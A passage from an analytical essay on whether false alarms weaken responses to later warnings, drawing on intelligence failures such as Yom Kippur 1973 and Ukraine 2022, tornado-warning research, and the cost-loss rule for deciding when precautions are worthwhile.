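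A false alarm followed by a missed warning doesn't prove either theory. Agencies that often give warnings will nearly always have had a recent false alarm, so a historian can find one before almost any disaster. In December 1998 the CIA told President Clinton that allies of Osama bin Laden might hijack an American airliner. The authorities tightened security at New York's airports until the end of January, and the FBI found nothing to support the report. The aviation authorities ordered no such measures in the summer of 2001, before the attacks of September 11. The 9/11 Commission describes the 1998 alert but does not report that it made anyone less careful in 2001. A convincing case for either theory needs testimony that the earlier alarm influenced people, and some reason to prefer that explanation to others.

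### Israel in 1973

In spring 1973, Israel received reports that Egypt would attack in mid-May to recover the Sinai Peninsula, which it had lost in 1967. Defence minister Moshe Dayan and army chief of staff David Elazar began to prepare for war in an expensive alert called Blue-White. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, thought an attack unlikely, and none came. On October 6, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur, Egypt and Syria attacked before Israel had mobilised its reserves. More than 2,600 Israeli soldiers died in the war.

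Zeira later linked his mistake to earlier alarms, saying that an officer who sees troops massing along the Suez Canal for the fourth time takes it for a drill, according to The Times of Israel's *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures*. The official inquiry, the Agranat Commission (1974), found that his analysts had explained the Egyptian build-up as an exercise like earlier ones, although it was larger than any before it. Zeira had also looked like a better judge than the men who had prepared for war when the May alert ended quietly. A false alarm can therefore give sceptics more influence within an institution even if nobody's threshold changes.

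But Zeira was already sceptical in May, before that alarm could have affected him. His analysts believed that Egypt would not start a war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Israelis later called this belief "the conception". It was based on good information, but the analysts did not notice that in 1972 the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, had stopped waiting for such weapons and decided on a more limited war. The false alarm in May probably strengthened the conception but cannot have created it.

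*The collapse of the Israeli intelligence's conception* reports that fighter aircraft from Libya and Iraq arrived in Egypt in April 1973, which met the analysts' own condition for war. The Israeli government held long discussions and ordered the army to prepare for a war at the end of the summer. The spring alarm therefore at first made Israel's leaders take war more seriously, but they ignored the order in late September and early October, when it mattered.

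The May alarm may not have been false. According to a retrospective account released by the CIA (2012), the agency had credible information in May 1973 from well-placed Egyptians that Sadat was serious and that it would be naive to think he was bluffing. If he intended to attack in May and then postponed, Dayan and Elazar were wrong only about the date, and their colleagues learned the wrong lesson from the quiet summer.

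Other historians doubt that the failure was mainly one of intelligence. Prime Minister Golda Meir said on television that evening that Israel had not been surprised. Kipnis (2023) takes her claim seriously and stresses a political choice that Sadat had forced on Israel's leaders at the beginning of the year. King Hussein of Jordan met Meir secretly in September, but Brookings' *Enigma* notes that people still dispute whether he explicitly warned her of an attack.

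The army did take some precautions. *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* (Even, 2019) describes how Elazar put the regular army on high alert on October 5 and reinforced the front line. The Agranat Commission thought he should have recommended calling up some of the reserves at the beginning of that week. Perhaps the memory of the false alarm in May affected the decision about reserves most, since calling them up takes people away from their jobs, while putting regular troops on alert costs much less.

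### After the strike on al-Shifa

On August 7, 1998, al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. Thirteen days later, US Navy ships fired cruise missiles at training camps in Afghanistan and at al-Shifa, a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan. The CIA had reported that soil from near the factory contained a chemical used to make the nerve gas VX. An intelligence specialist on the White House staff had at first advised that the administration would need much better evidence. But Sandy Berger, the national security adviser, had wondered what might happen if the United States spared the factory and someone released nerve gas in the New York subway two weeks later.

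Journalists who visited the ruins found what seemed to be a harmless factory. Nobody has independently confirmed the CIA's assessment, though Clinton, Berger and other officials told the Commission that they still believed it. According to an article in The New York Review of Books, testimony about a different compound a few miles away suggested that the Americans might have hit the wrong target. If they did, the warning was at least partly right.

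Over the next nine months officials considered several strikes on bin Laden and carried out none. In December an informant placed him in the governor's residence in Kandahar, and in February 1999 he was visiting a hunting camp in the desert. In May several sources tracked him in and around Kandahar for five days and nights. One senior officer compared that opportunity to an easy pitch in baseball and expected a missile strike.

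Official accounts differ on how far al-Shifa explains this restraint. The 9/11 Commission's *Staff Statement No. 6*, which presented initial findings, says that the controversy over Sudan "shadowed future discussions" about how good the intelligence on other targets had to be. The Commission's final report lists the nature of the evidence on al-Shifa as only one of four influences that "likely had a cumulative effect on future decisions about the use of force". The others were the failure to kill bin Laden, the intense partisanship of the time, and the accusation that Clinton had attacked to distract people from a sex scandal. The report adds that Berger said he had felt no constraint.

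Berger's denial does not settle the question, because people do not always notice what influences them. A Pentagon memo written a week after the strikes is some evidence on the other side. In it, Walter Slocombe argued that the experience had confirmed the need for a clear rationale before using force. But he also thought the remaining targets were poor, which was a good reason for restraint whatever had happened in Sudan.

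Officials had other reasons for not striking bin Laden. In December they thought the intelligence was only about half reliable and feared a strike would kill or injure perhaps 300 people. In February they worried about hitting members of the ruling family of the United Arab Emirates, an ally against terrorism. Military officers recalled the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran in 1980 and the deaths of American soldiers in Somalia in 1993. Berger and others also thought a missed strike would make bin Laden look stronger. Caution turned out to be right in December at least, because bin Laden left his room unexpectedly and the missiles would have missed him.

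In May 1999 American aircraft had just bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because of faulty intelligence, and critics were attacking the CIA for this second mistake. The Commission thinks this may have made officials more cautious. Belgrade is a more likely explanation than al-Shifa for the hesitation that month, because it was more recent and the US government admitted the error, whereas Clinton and his advisers still defended the strike on al-Shifa.

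From then until September 2001, policymakers did not actively consider another missile strike on bin Laden. This looks like the hot stove effect, since nobody could learn whether a better-aimed strike would work. But the CIA kept looking for ways to capture him, and the failed strike had shown officials that the missiles took hours to prepare and reach their targets, which was a real problem because bin Laden moved often.

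### Iraq and the warnings about Ukraine

American and British officials gave their allies unusually detailed warnings before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, but many of the allies did not believe them. Shaun Walker, a Guardian journalist, interviewed more than 100 officials and other insiders to find out why, and the Taipei Times republished his account in February 2026. An unnamed European foreign minister reminded Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, of having believed the Americans about Iraq in 2003. John Foreman, the British defence attaché in Moscow, met attachés from other NATO countries every two weeks and tried to persuade them. He called their reluctance to believe the warnings "definitely a legacy of Iraq".

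The Americans and British made this distrust harder to overcome by concealing the sources of their most sensitive information. The minister recalled that they had asked the allies to take their word for it. They had asked much the same before the Iraq war, but this time they shared far more evidence.

The testimony is still thin. Foreman was describing other people's motives, and the minister is the only doubter Walker quotes who personally brought up Iraq. Most of the others said they had doubted because they thought Vladimir Putin was too rational to try a plan that was likely to fail. According to Russian estimates that a Western intelligence service obtained, Moscow expected only 10 percent of Ukrainians to fight. Even that would have been 4 million people, far too many for the force Russia had assembled. The French ambassador to Ukraine said that France had the same information about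 the troops but a different view of what Putin was thinking. Even Poland's intelligence service, usually suspicious of Russia, looked at the badly supplied recruits in Belarus and concluded they were there as a distraction.

Gustafson and colleagues call the French mistake mirror-imaging, which means assuming that an opponent weighs risks as you would. The French could have made this mistake even if nobody had been wrong about Iraq.

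If distrust of the Americans had been the main problem, evidence from other sources should have been more persuasive. In February 2022 Ukraine's own border guards intercepted a message in which the commander of a Chechen unit in Belarus told his leader that his men would soon be in Kyiv. According to one of Walker's sources, President Volodymyr Zelensky heard the recording and was still not convinced. Iraq does not explain this reaction. Zelensky feared that talk of war would cause panic and wreck the economy, which he suspected was Putin's real plan, and his chief of staff thought that Russia preferred operations it could deny.

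There had also been more recent alarms. In April 2021, Russian troops massed near Ukraine, and American intelligence suggested that Putin might use a speech to make the case for military action. President Biden called Putin and proposed a summit. The speech was mild, and Russia announced the end of its exercises. Gustafson and colleagues report that Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, later said the Americans and British had got the timing right after getting it wrong on earlier occasions. A German official who doubted the Americans and British in February 2022 may have been thinking of January.

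Bayoumi (2026), in *America lied about the Iraq war. Then they weren't believed about Ukraine*, argues that European governments ignored the warnings largely because they no longer trusted American and British intelligence. Walker's interviews support a weaker conclusion. Iraq made some officials more suspicious, but the belief that an invasion would be foolish appears in more of the testimony. That belief also explains why people who had their own evidence doubted an invasion would happen.

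The agencies that gave the warning are also an important counterexample to the idea that blame simply raises an agency's threshold for predicting a war. The CIA and Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, had both been wrong about Iraq, so on that view they should have been the most reluctant. Huw Dylan, a historian of intelligence, told Walker that scepticism is usually safer for analysts, because someone who predicts a momentous event has more to answer for if it does not happen. American officials still went to Kyiv, Brussels and Moscow to warn of a war.

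The agencies had much better evidence than they'd had on Iraq. Satellites showed tens of thousands of troops near the border, and intercepted messages described actions that made little sense without an invasion. Evidence this strong can justify a warning even under a higher threshold, so the warning doesn't prove that the agencies kept the same threshold after Iraq. But it shows that an institution can still issue a warning after a humiliating false alarm when it has good evidence.

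The same agencies then wrongly expected Kyiv to fall within days or weeks. Gustafson and colleagues suggest that American analysts were still smarting from the rapid collapse of Afghanistan's government in 2021 and reluctant to be optimistic about Ukraine. In November 2021 Ukraine's new defence minister, Oleksiy Reznikov, asked the Pentagon for more and better weapons, and it refused. He compared his country to a neighbour with three days to live, to whom people offer pity but no expensive medicine.

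The French were right that conquering Ukraine would be extremely expensive, but wrong to assume that Putin knew it too. The Americans were readier than the French to believe that Russia would attack, but slower to believe that Ukraine would hold out. Either side's record is therefore hard to describe as a single threshold that was too high or too low. Institutions may learn separate lessons about separate questions, and the lesson of Afghanistan had little to do with the lesson of Iraq.

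### The influenza pandemic of 2009

In June 2009 the World Health Organization declared a pandemic of a new strain of H1N1 influenza. Researchers later estimated that the pandemic killed between about 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year, but it was much milder than governments had prepared for. France ordered 94 million doses of vaccine and vaccinated fewer than 6 million people. In 2010 the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights body, complained of wasted public money and unjustified fears. The following year, an independent committee found no wrongdoing by the WHO. Many people remember the episode as a false alarm, although the danger was real and governments had overestimated its severity.

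Guinea reported an Ebola outbreak in March 2014. The WHO did not declare an international emergency until August 8, when nearly 1,000 people had died. The outbreak eventually killed more than 11,000. Some writers on global health have suggested that the criticism over influenza had made the WHO afraid of another false alarm.

This is plausible, but officials gave other reasons at the time. The Associated Press published internal documents in 2015 that show they feared angering the affected countries, damaging their economies and disrupting the pilgrimage to Mecca. Past Ebola outbreaks had also ended after a few hundred cases at most, which suggested that this one would too. The WHO had cut its budget for outbreaks and crises by about half, so it had less money to respond with. And in May 2014, three months before it declared an emergency over Ebola, it had declared one over polio. It is unlikely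 to have done that if 2009 had made it unwilling to declare emergencies in general.

After heavy criticism for its delay over Ebola, the WHO moved faster on Zika, a mosquito-borne virus. It declared an emergency in February 2016, when scientists still only suspected that the virus had caused a cluster of birth defects in Brazil. The WHO may have lowered its threshold in reaction to the criticism, as part of the beta-shift cycle, but the suspicion proved correct, so the lower threshold did not produce a false alarm.

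After the 2009 pandemic, the French state had well over a billion masks in storage, but when COVID-19 arrived it had little more than 100 million surgical masks for adults and no reserve of the more protective kind. French politicians and journalists have often blamed the decline on the memory of 2009, when critics mocked the health minister, Roselyne Bachelot, for buying far too much vaccine.

The timing only partly fits. The government stopped replacing the more protective masks in the years after the pandemic, and in 2013 it made employers, including hospitals, responsible for buying their own. But a French Senate inquiry found that the state still had about 750 million surgical masks at the end of 2017. Most of these were gone two years later. After tests showed that many no longer met the required standard, officials had old masks destroyed and ordered far fewer new ones. The memory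 of 2009 may have made it easier to put off the expense, but changes in policy, expired stock and slow purchasing would have reduced the reserve anyway.

### A false alarm that did not prevent the next programme

The American swine flu programme of 1976 should have left a much stronger memory. The government vaccinated about 40 million people against an epidemic that never came, then stopped in December because some of them had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated. David Sencer, the director of the Centers for Disease Control, lost his job. If a false alarm makes institutions avoid responses that hurt them, American officials should have been very reluctant to vaccinate the population against another swine flu.

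In 2009 U.S. health officials again ran a mass vaccination campaign against swine flu, and about 80 million Americans received the vaccine. They had good reason to act, because the new virus was already spreading around the world, whereas the 1976 virus had infected soldiers at a single army base. As with Ukraine, the earlier false alarm may have raised the threshold for acting, but the new evidence was strong enough to exceed it. Thirty-three years had also passed, and few of the people in charge had been in office in 1976.

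But Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg had studied the earlier failure, completing a history of the programme in 1978 for Joseph Califano, the new health secretary. One of their main criticisms was that officials had made a single decision to produce the vaccine and give it to everyone, which left them no natural point to reconsider when no epidemic appeared. In 2009 the government ordered and tested a vaccine before deciding whether to use it. Fineberg later chaired the committee that reviewed the WHO's handling of the 2009 pandemic.

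This change let officials prepare early and wait for better evidence before taking the step that could do harm. It did not require them to become more or less willing to respond to a warning. The beta-shift cycle does not allow for this kind of learning, but Tetlock and Mellers would presumably welcome it, since their main complaint is that blame distracts institutions from improving their methods.

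### From missed attacks to false alarms

The cycle should also run from missed warnings to false alarms, and the best-known example is the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons that followed September 11. Politicians face pressure to say they will tolerate no risk of another attack. Tetlock and Mellers point out that, taken literally, this would oblige intelligence agencies to accept an unlimited number of false alarms. They cite the journalist Ron Suskind's report that Vice President Dick Cheney found even a 1 percent chance of missing Iraqi weapons intolerable. If a government acts on dangers that each have a 1 percent chance of being real, about 99 of every 100 of those actions will prove unnecessary.

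September 11 cannot fully explain why American intelligence overestimated Iraq's weapons, since Britain's intelligence services did the same and nobody had blamed them for failing to stop those attacks. Britain and the United States had both underestimated Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War. Lord Butler's official 2004 review found that British analysts had tended to overreact to earlier errors, which made them lean towards the worst case. The American inquiry into Iraq found much the same about American analysts. This evidence for the cycle is stronger than the evidence for most of the swings towards caution, because two inquiries in different countries reached the same conclusion about analysts who had made the same earlier mistake. But a lower threshold for raising an alarm does not explain why some of the evidence was false, or why the American and British governments chose war.

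Some European officials moved the same way after 2022. One German official told Walker that the main lesson of Ukraine was to work with worst-case scenarios much more. Officials who take that advice will probably miss fewer wars, but they will also prepare for some that never come, which may be expensive.

Israel's experience suggests that such a lesson can last for decades and still not prevent another surprise. In 1977, when Sadat flew to Israel to begin peace talks, military intelligence thought his visit might be a deception. A later head of the service, Amos Yadlin, said the trauma of 1973 had made its analysts hesitant and too preoccupied with warning of war. Generations of its officers studied the Agranat Commission's report as a cautionary tale. On October 7, 2023, Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza and killed about 1,200 people. Israeli intelligence had obtained a Hamas plan for such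 an attack more than a year earlier but judged that the group could not carry it out.

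## Whether false alarms make people ignore the next warning

Historical episodes rarely show how much a false alarm weakened the response to the next warning, because so much else changed in between. Researchers call this weakening the *cry-wolf effect*, and they can measure it better when one agency warns the same people about the same danger many times. Tornado warnings in the United States are useful for studying it because about three in four prove false.

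### Waiting for a shock

The best-known laboratory work is by the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, who collected it in his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*. In his basic experiment, the experimenter told volunteers they would soon receive an electric shock, cancelled it, and then announced another. The volunteers showed less fear the second time. In later versions, they could also protect themselves. The warning came in three stages over three minutes, and most of those who protected themselves did so as soon as the first stage began. False alarms affected both fear and protective action, and Breznitz changed the procedure in a further experiment to try to separate the two effects.

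Fear needs to be distinguished from belief because a calmer person may still believe the warning. In *Termination of a stressful task reduces fear of an approaching shock*, Hess and Breznitz had 96 people wait six minutes for a shock they could not avoid. Half also had to do a stressful task, which ended 30 seconds before the shock was due. After the task ended, their heart rates indicated less fear, although the shock was just as certain. Breznitz's false alarms were also artificial, since each episode lasted minutes and the person who cancelled one threat issued the next.

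### Tornado deaths

The US National Weather Service tracks its *false-alarm ratio*, the share of its warnings that prove false. Because tornadoes are rare, this ratio can be high even for a forecaster with a low *false-alarm rate*, which in signal detection theory is the share of non-events that are wrongly given a warning.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios. It controlled for other factors, such as each tornado's strength and how much warning people had. If an area's ratio was one standard deviation higher, a comparable tornado there killed 12 to 29 percent more people and injured 14 to 32 percent more. The ranges reflect different ways of defining the area and the period.

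These are large effects, but Simmons and Sutter counted casualties and did not observe whether anyone ignored a warning. Any difference between areas that they did not control for could look like an effect of false alarms. For instance, where forecasters struggle to predict tornadoes, residents might also find it hard to see one coming.

They also estimated that false alarms led to about as many deaths as longer notice prevented. If so, the Weather Service could not reduce casualties just by warning more or less readily. In 2017 The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported that forecasters had since raised their threshold for issuing warnings. Their skill had stayed the same, so they gave fewer false alarms but missed more tornadoes. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms had merit, though his own estimates imply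 that the gains and losses should roughly cancel out.

### What people say they did

Surveys come closer to measuring behaviour. In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) asked people in a large regional survey how accurate they thought their warnings were, how much they trusted the Weather Service and what they would do if warned. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2013) had presented related work under the same title, based on an internet survey of 4,006 people in tornado-prone regions. People who thought the system made more errors trusted it less, and those who trusted it less were less likely to say they would protect themselves. Both false alarms and missed tornadoes damaged trust, so forecasters cannot protect their reputation simply by issuing fewer warnings. The main weakness is that the warning was hypothetical. The link could also run the other way,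 since people who already distrust an agency may remember more of its mistakes.

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues completed 804 telephone interviews about real warnings. They called households soon after 17 weather events, each in a different place, between 2008 and 2010. Where the official false-alarm ratio was higher, fewer people had taken protective action. The study's estimates imply that a ratio ten percentage points higher cut the odds of taking any protective action by about 18 percent, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing by about 39 percent.

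Trainor and colleagues urged caution about this result, with good reason. Only 11 percent of the households they tried to reach took part, and nearly a third of those interviewed were over 65. Each place had a single official ratio, so the comparison depends more on the 17 places than on the 804 people interviewed. The events ranged from a false alarm in Denver to violent tornadoes in Kansas and Oklahoma, and people had more reason to shelter from some than from others.

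*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no such effect in four online surveys of just over 4,000 adults in the southeastern United States. The official false alarm ratio in a person's county did not predict whether they had acted on a past warning. The published margins of error imply that a ratio ten percentage points higher could have lowered the odds of acting by about 6 percent at most, far less than Trainor and colleagues found, so sample size alone does not explain the result. But Lim and colleagues were mostly comparing counties with high ratios to counties with even higher ones. The average ratio was about 87 percent, and about 30 percent of respondents lived in counties where every recent tornado warning had been false. False alarms may already have made people in these counties less likely to act, so that a higher ratio made little further difference.

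Lim and colleagues also found that people who thought false alarms were more frequent were slightly more likely to have taken shelter or other precautions. Each additional 10 points on a 100-point scale of perceived frequency went with about 8 percent higher odds of having done so. This does not show that false alarms make people careful, because someone who takes shelter at every warning has more occasion to notice that no tornado came. Respondents also rated how often false alarms happened, not what share of warnings were false, so a person who received many warnings could give a high answer and still think most of them were right. People who rated the alerts as more accurate were also more likely to have acted. Jauernic and van den Broeke (2017), whom Lim and colleagues cite, found instead that students in Nebraska who perceived more false alarms were less likely to seek shelter.

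### Why the findings conflict

Part of the conflict arises because people do not know the official false alarm ratio. The people Lim and colleagues surveyed estimated it at 39 percent on average, less than half the true figure, and their guesses barely correlated with their own county's record. Almost two-thirds of the people Trainor and colleagues interviewed rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 out of 10, though more than half of all warnings in most of these areas had been false. Ripberger and colleagues, however, found that perceptions partly reflected experience. Still, studies of official and perceived ratios largely measure different things, so there is no reason to expect their results to agree.

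Oddly, in the study by Trainor and colleagues, the official false alarm ratio predicted people's behaviour, but the ratio they perceived did not. People may learn from false alarms without being able to estimate how often they occur, or the 17 places may have differed in some other way that explains the result.

People also disagree with forecasters about what a false alarm is. The Weather Service counts a warning as false if the tornado touches down outside the warned area or after the warning expires, but a family that watches a funnel cloud pass just beyond the boundary may think the warning was a good one. If a tornado instead hits a farm at the far end of the county, the warning counts as correct, though a family elsewhere in the county that spent half an hour in the cellar under a clear sky may consider it a false alarm. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm,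 41 percent described a reasonable warning of something that did not happen as predicted. Another 35 percent described a warning that nobody should have given, and some of them thought forecasters had lied. About 7 percent described a siren test or a malfunction.

These definitions suggest that a false alarm may reduce trust only slightly if people understand why it happened. The Weather Service has no system for telling the public that a warning was false, or why. Even so, the people Lim and colleagues surveyed reported much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, and no more anger. About 58 percent said a false alarm would make them more likely to follow the next warning, though 44 percent said it would make them more critical. But it is easy to give a responsible answer in a survey. In the interviews by Trainor and colleagues, the way people defined a false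 alarm did not predict whether they took shelter. None of these surveys compared explained false alarms with unexplained ones.

### Salting the roads

Experiments, unlike surveys, can control the number of false alarms. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), students played the manager of a road maintenance company. On each of 60 winter nights, they saw a temperature forecast and decided whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 of play money, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was above 20 percent. Most of the students received advice from a computerised aid, and some of these also saw the probability of freezing. The aid advised salting more readily for some groups than for others.

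*Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, LeClerc's 2014 doctoral thesis, gives the detailed results for 354 students. The compliance score compares their choices with those of students who had no aid, and a score of 1.00 means the advice made no difference.

| Chance of freezing at which the aid advised salting | False alarms | Freezing nights missed | Compliance, advice alone | Compliance, advice and probability |
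|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 of 56 | 0 of 18 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| 20% | 29 of 45 | 2 of 18 | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| 30% | 18 of 30 | 6 of 18 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| 40% | 8 of 15 | 11 of 18 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Students followed the aid that gave the most false alarms less than the two middle ones. LeClerc and Joslyn considered this cry-wolf effect significant but moderate, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. Yet students also ignored the aid that gave the fewest false alarms, probably because it missed most of the freezing nights. Raising an aid's threshold from 20 to 30 percent made no significant difference to compliance, trust or the quality of decisions.

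It was a mistake to ignore the alarmist aid. Following it every night gave an expected loss of about $960 a night, compared with about $1,080 for the choices made by students who had only its advice. Students were right to use their own judgement with the 40 percent aid, because following it would have cost about $1,140 a night, while their own choices cost about $1,040. A weaker response to a warning can therefore be either an error or a sensible reaction to a bad source, and we can't tell which by counting how many people complied.

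Stating the probability helped more than cutting false alarms. Among students with the 20 percent aid, it raised compliance and reduced the expected loss from about $1,050 a night to $990. Across all four aids, it raised trust slightly, from 2.5 to 2.7 on a six-point scale. PreventionWeb's *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* describes two further experiments, in which people trusted tornado warnings more and understood the danger better when the warnings included probabilities. But some colour-coded versions caused misunderstandings.

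The main weakness of the road-salting experiment is that nobody was in danger. The experiment also compared a narrow range of false-alarm ratios, from 53 to 68 percent. Changing the threshold also changed the number of misses, so the design cannot isolate the effect of false alarms.

### Warnings without a track record

Tornado warnings come from one agency, concern one danger and prove right or wrong within hours. With an unprecedented threat, people have to decide which earlier warnings are comparable. Someone who repeatedly predicts the same catastrophe for dates that pass without it is in much the same position as the Weather Service, and might lose a little trust. It is much less clear that people distrust a new warning because other people were wrong about other dangers. None of these studies tested that, or even whether false tornado alarms make people slower to flee a hurricane.

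They also did not test the effect of reading about false alarms, as someone does with a list of past panics. LeClerc reviews evidence that people often give a rare event too much weight when someone describes its odds, and too little when they learn the odds from many cases in which it mostly did not happen. This evidence suggests that a person who had only heard an unprecedented danger described might overrate it, while a resident who has sat through twenty false tornado warnings is more likely to underrate the next one.

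People may also be more willing to act on a warning they doubt when the response is easy, such as going down to the cellar for a few minutes. But Baker's (1991) hurricane research, which LeClerc cites, found that most people who had evacuated unnecessarily would do so again, even though evacuation is expensive and disruptive.

Probabilities may also help less with unprecedented threats. The students saw each night whether the roads froze, so they could judge over time how good the forecasts were. Nobody can check a stated 5 percent chance of an unprecedented catastrophe this way. A low probability can also discourage a worthwhile response. In an earlier version of the road-salting task, salting was the better choice when the chance of freezing was about 17 percent or higher. But when the chance was between 17 and 23 percent, students who saw the probability salted less often than those who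 saw only a temperature.

LeClerc suggested that forecasters might avoid this problem by comparing a rare event's current chance with its usual chance. Before the snowstorm of October 2011, for example, New York had not had measurable October snow since 1952, so even a small chance of it was far above normal. Forecasters can't make that comparison for an unprecedented danger, because nobody knows how often it usually happens.

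## How much evidence should be needed before acting

In the road-salting experiment, salting was worthwhile above a 20 percent chance of freezing because it cost a fifth as much as leaving an icy road unsalted. Meteorologists have used this reasoning since the early twentieth century to work out when people should protect themselves against bad weather. The method works for any danger if someone can estimate the cost of protection and the cost of going without it.

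### The cost-loss rule

Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, sets out the reasoning for people who use weather forecasts. Suppose that a precaution costs C whether or not the danger is real, and prevents a loss of L when it is. Call the probability of danger q. Anyone who acts pays C. Anyone who does not act loses L with probability q and otherwise loses nothing, which comes to qL on average. Acting is therefore cheaper when C is less than qL, or in other words when

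q > C/L

The ratio of the cost of protection to the loss it prevents, C/L, is often small. Studies that Richardson cites put it at 0.125 for gritting winter roads, between 0.02 and 0.05 for protecting orchards, and 0.03 for drying raisins. A raisin grower should therefore act when the chance of bad weather exceeds 3 percent.

The rule assumes that the precaution works. If it prevents only half the loss, the threshold doubles. The rule also assumes that people can measure C and L on the same scale, which is hard when the precaution restricts freedom and the danger threatens lives. The calculation minimises the average cost over many decisions, so it suits a road manager with a whole winter of cold nights better than a society facing a disaster it could not recover from. Richardson allows for this by replacing money with *utility*, a measure of how much an outcome matters to the person deciding,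 so that a ruinous loss can count for more than its monetary value. The rule also treats the decision as made once, with no option to wait and learn more.

The rule usefully separates a question of fact from a question of value. Forecasters can estimate q, but they cannot choose the right threshold for other people without knowing what those people stand to lose. Tetlock and Mellers also want intelligence agencies to keep the two questions apart, because quarrels over estimates are often really about which error would be worse. If an analyst thinks an attack is 5 percent likely but reports 30 percent because it would be so terrible, the harm is counted twice, since a sensible policymaker will already have lowered the threshold to account for it.

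### Cheap and drastic responses to the same alarms

In history A, officials raised 60 alarms about 200 threats and caught 16 of the 20 real dangers. Suppose each danger that nobody prevents causes a loss of 50. If the officials ignore every alarm, they lose 1,000. If they respond to every alarm with a precaution that costs 1, they pay 60 for precautions and lose 200 to the four dangers they missed, a total of 260. But if the precaution costs 30, they pay 1,800 and still lose the 200, a total of 2,000, which is twice what they would lose by doing nothing.

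| Cost of each precaution | Threshold (C/L) | Never act | Act on every alarm | Act on all 200 threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1,000 | 260 | 200 |
| 5 | 10% | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 30 | 60% | 1,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 |

An alarm from these officials is right 27 percent of the time, which is enough to justify the two cheaper precautions but not the drastic one. The cheapest is worth taking even without an alarm, because 3 percent of the threats that prompt no alarm are real. The alarms are therefore useful only for precautions of middling cost. Richardson found the same pattern in yes-or-no forecasts of rain five days ahead. The forecasts didn't help people for whom the ratio of the cost of protection to the loss it would prevent was below about 0.2 or above about 0.6. Those below the range would have done at least as well by always protecting themselves, and those above it by never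 doing so.

When the possible loss is much larger than the cost of preventing it, a good policy will produce mostly false alarms. Someone who spends $1 to prevent a $50 loss whenever the danger is 2 percent likely will, on average, act needlessly 49 times out of 50 and still break even. A long list of their false alarms is therefore not by itself evidence of bad judgement. A critic would also need to know how much all the responses cost and how much loss they prevented.

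The same arithmetic is an argument against drastic responses to weak evidence. A 1 percent threshold, like the one Dick Cheney reportedly applied to Iraqi weapons, makes sense for adding a name to a watchlist, but it would justify a preventive war only if the war did less than a hundredth of the harm it was meant to prevent. Emergency powers and coercive interrogation are also drastic measures, and people who defend them by citing the size of the threat have estimated L but not C.

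### Precautions with risks of their own

The losses from a precaution include any harm it does, such as the nerve disorder that some people developed after the 1976 swine flu vaccine. A government can repeal an emergency law, but deaths in a war it started by mistake are irreversible. If the precaution that costs 1 also has a 1 percent chance of causing a loss of 500, its expected total loss is 6, and the threshold for acting rises from 2 to 12 percent.

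The best-known alternative to weighing costs this way is the precautionary principle. Its mild form appears in the Rio Declaration of 1992, in which governments agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This is compatible with the cost-loss rule, which never requires certainty. The strong form appears in the Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials and activists issued in 1998. It puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity that might do harm.

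In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejected the strong form of the precautionary principle. He argued that every option carries some risk, including doing nothing, so a principle that forbids risky steps forbids every option. A regulator who keeps a new drug off the market until it is proven safe protects some patients from side effects but leaves others without treatment. Sunstein thought the principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. They dislike losses more than they like equal gains, tend to assume that nature is benign, and worry most about dangers that come easily to mind.

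Sunstein compared precaution to insurance and agreed that a low risk of disaster may justify spending money to prevent it. But he complained that people leave out part of the cost.

David Gee, who defends precaution in the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* (2013), is closer to this position than one might expect from the argument over the precautionary principle. Gee thinks the strength of evidence required should depend on the case and on what would be lost by acting and by not acting. Scientists need strong evidence before they accept that one thing causes another, but governments may have good reason to act on less. For three chemicals, including the drug DES, regulators acted promptly after doctors or victims reported four to seven cases of a very rare cancer or of damage to men's sperm. If Gee and Sunstein agreed on the figures for a particular hazard, they might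 well agree on what to do. They differ over which figures people usually leave out, with Sunstein pointing to the side effects of regulation and Gee to the harm companies do to others without paying for it.

Precautions also compete for limited money and attention. A government might find that precautions against hundreds of unlikely catastrophes each pass the test, yet be unable to take them all. It should then start with those that prevent the most expected harm per unit of cost. If the best alternative use of its money would prevent 5 units of harm per unit spent, a precaution must do at least as well, and the threshold for the one that costs 1 rises from 2 to 10 percent. This is a good reply to anyone who presents a single danger as though it were the only one, but it doesn't justify ignoring them all.

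### Small chances of enormous losses

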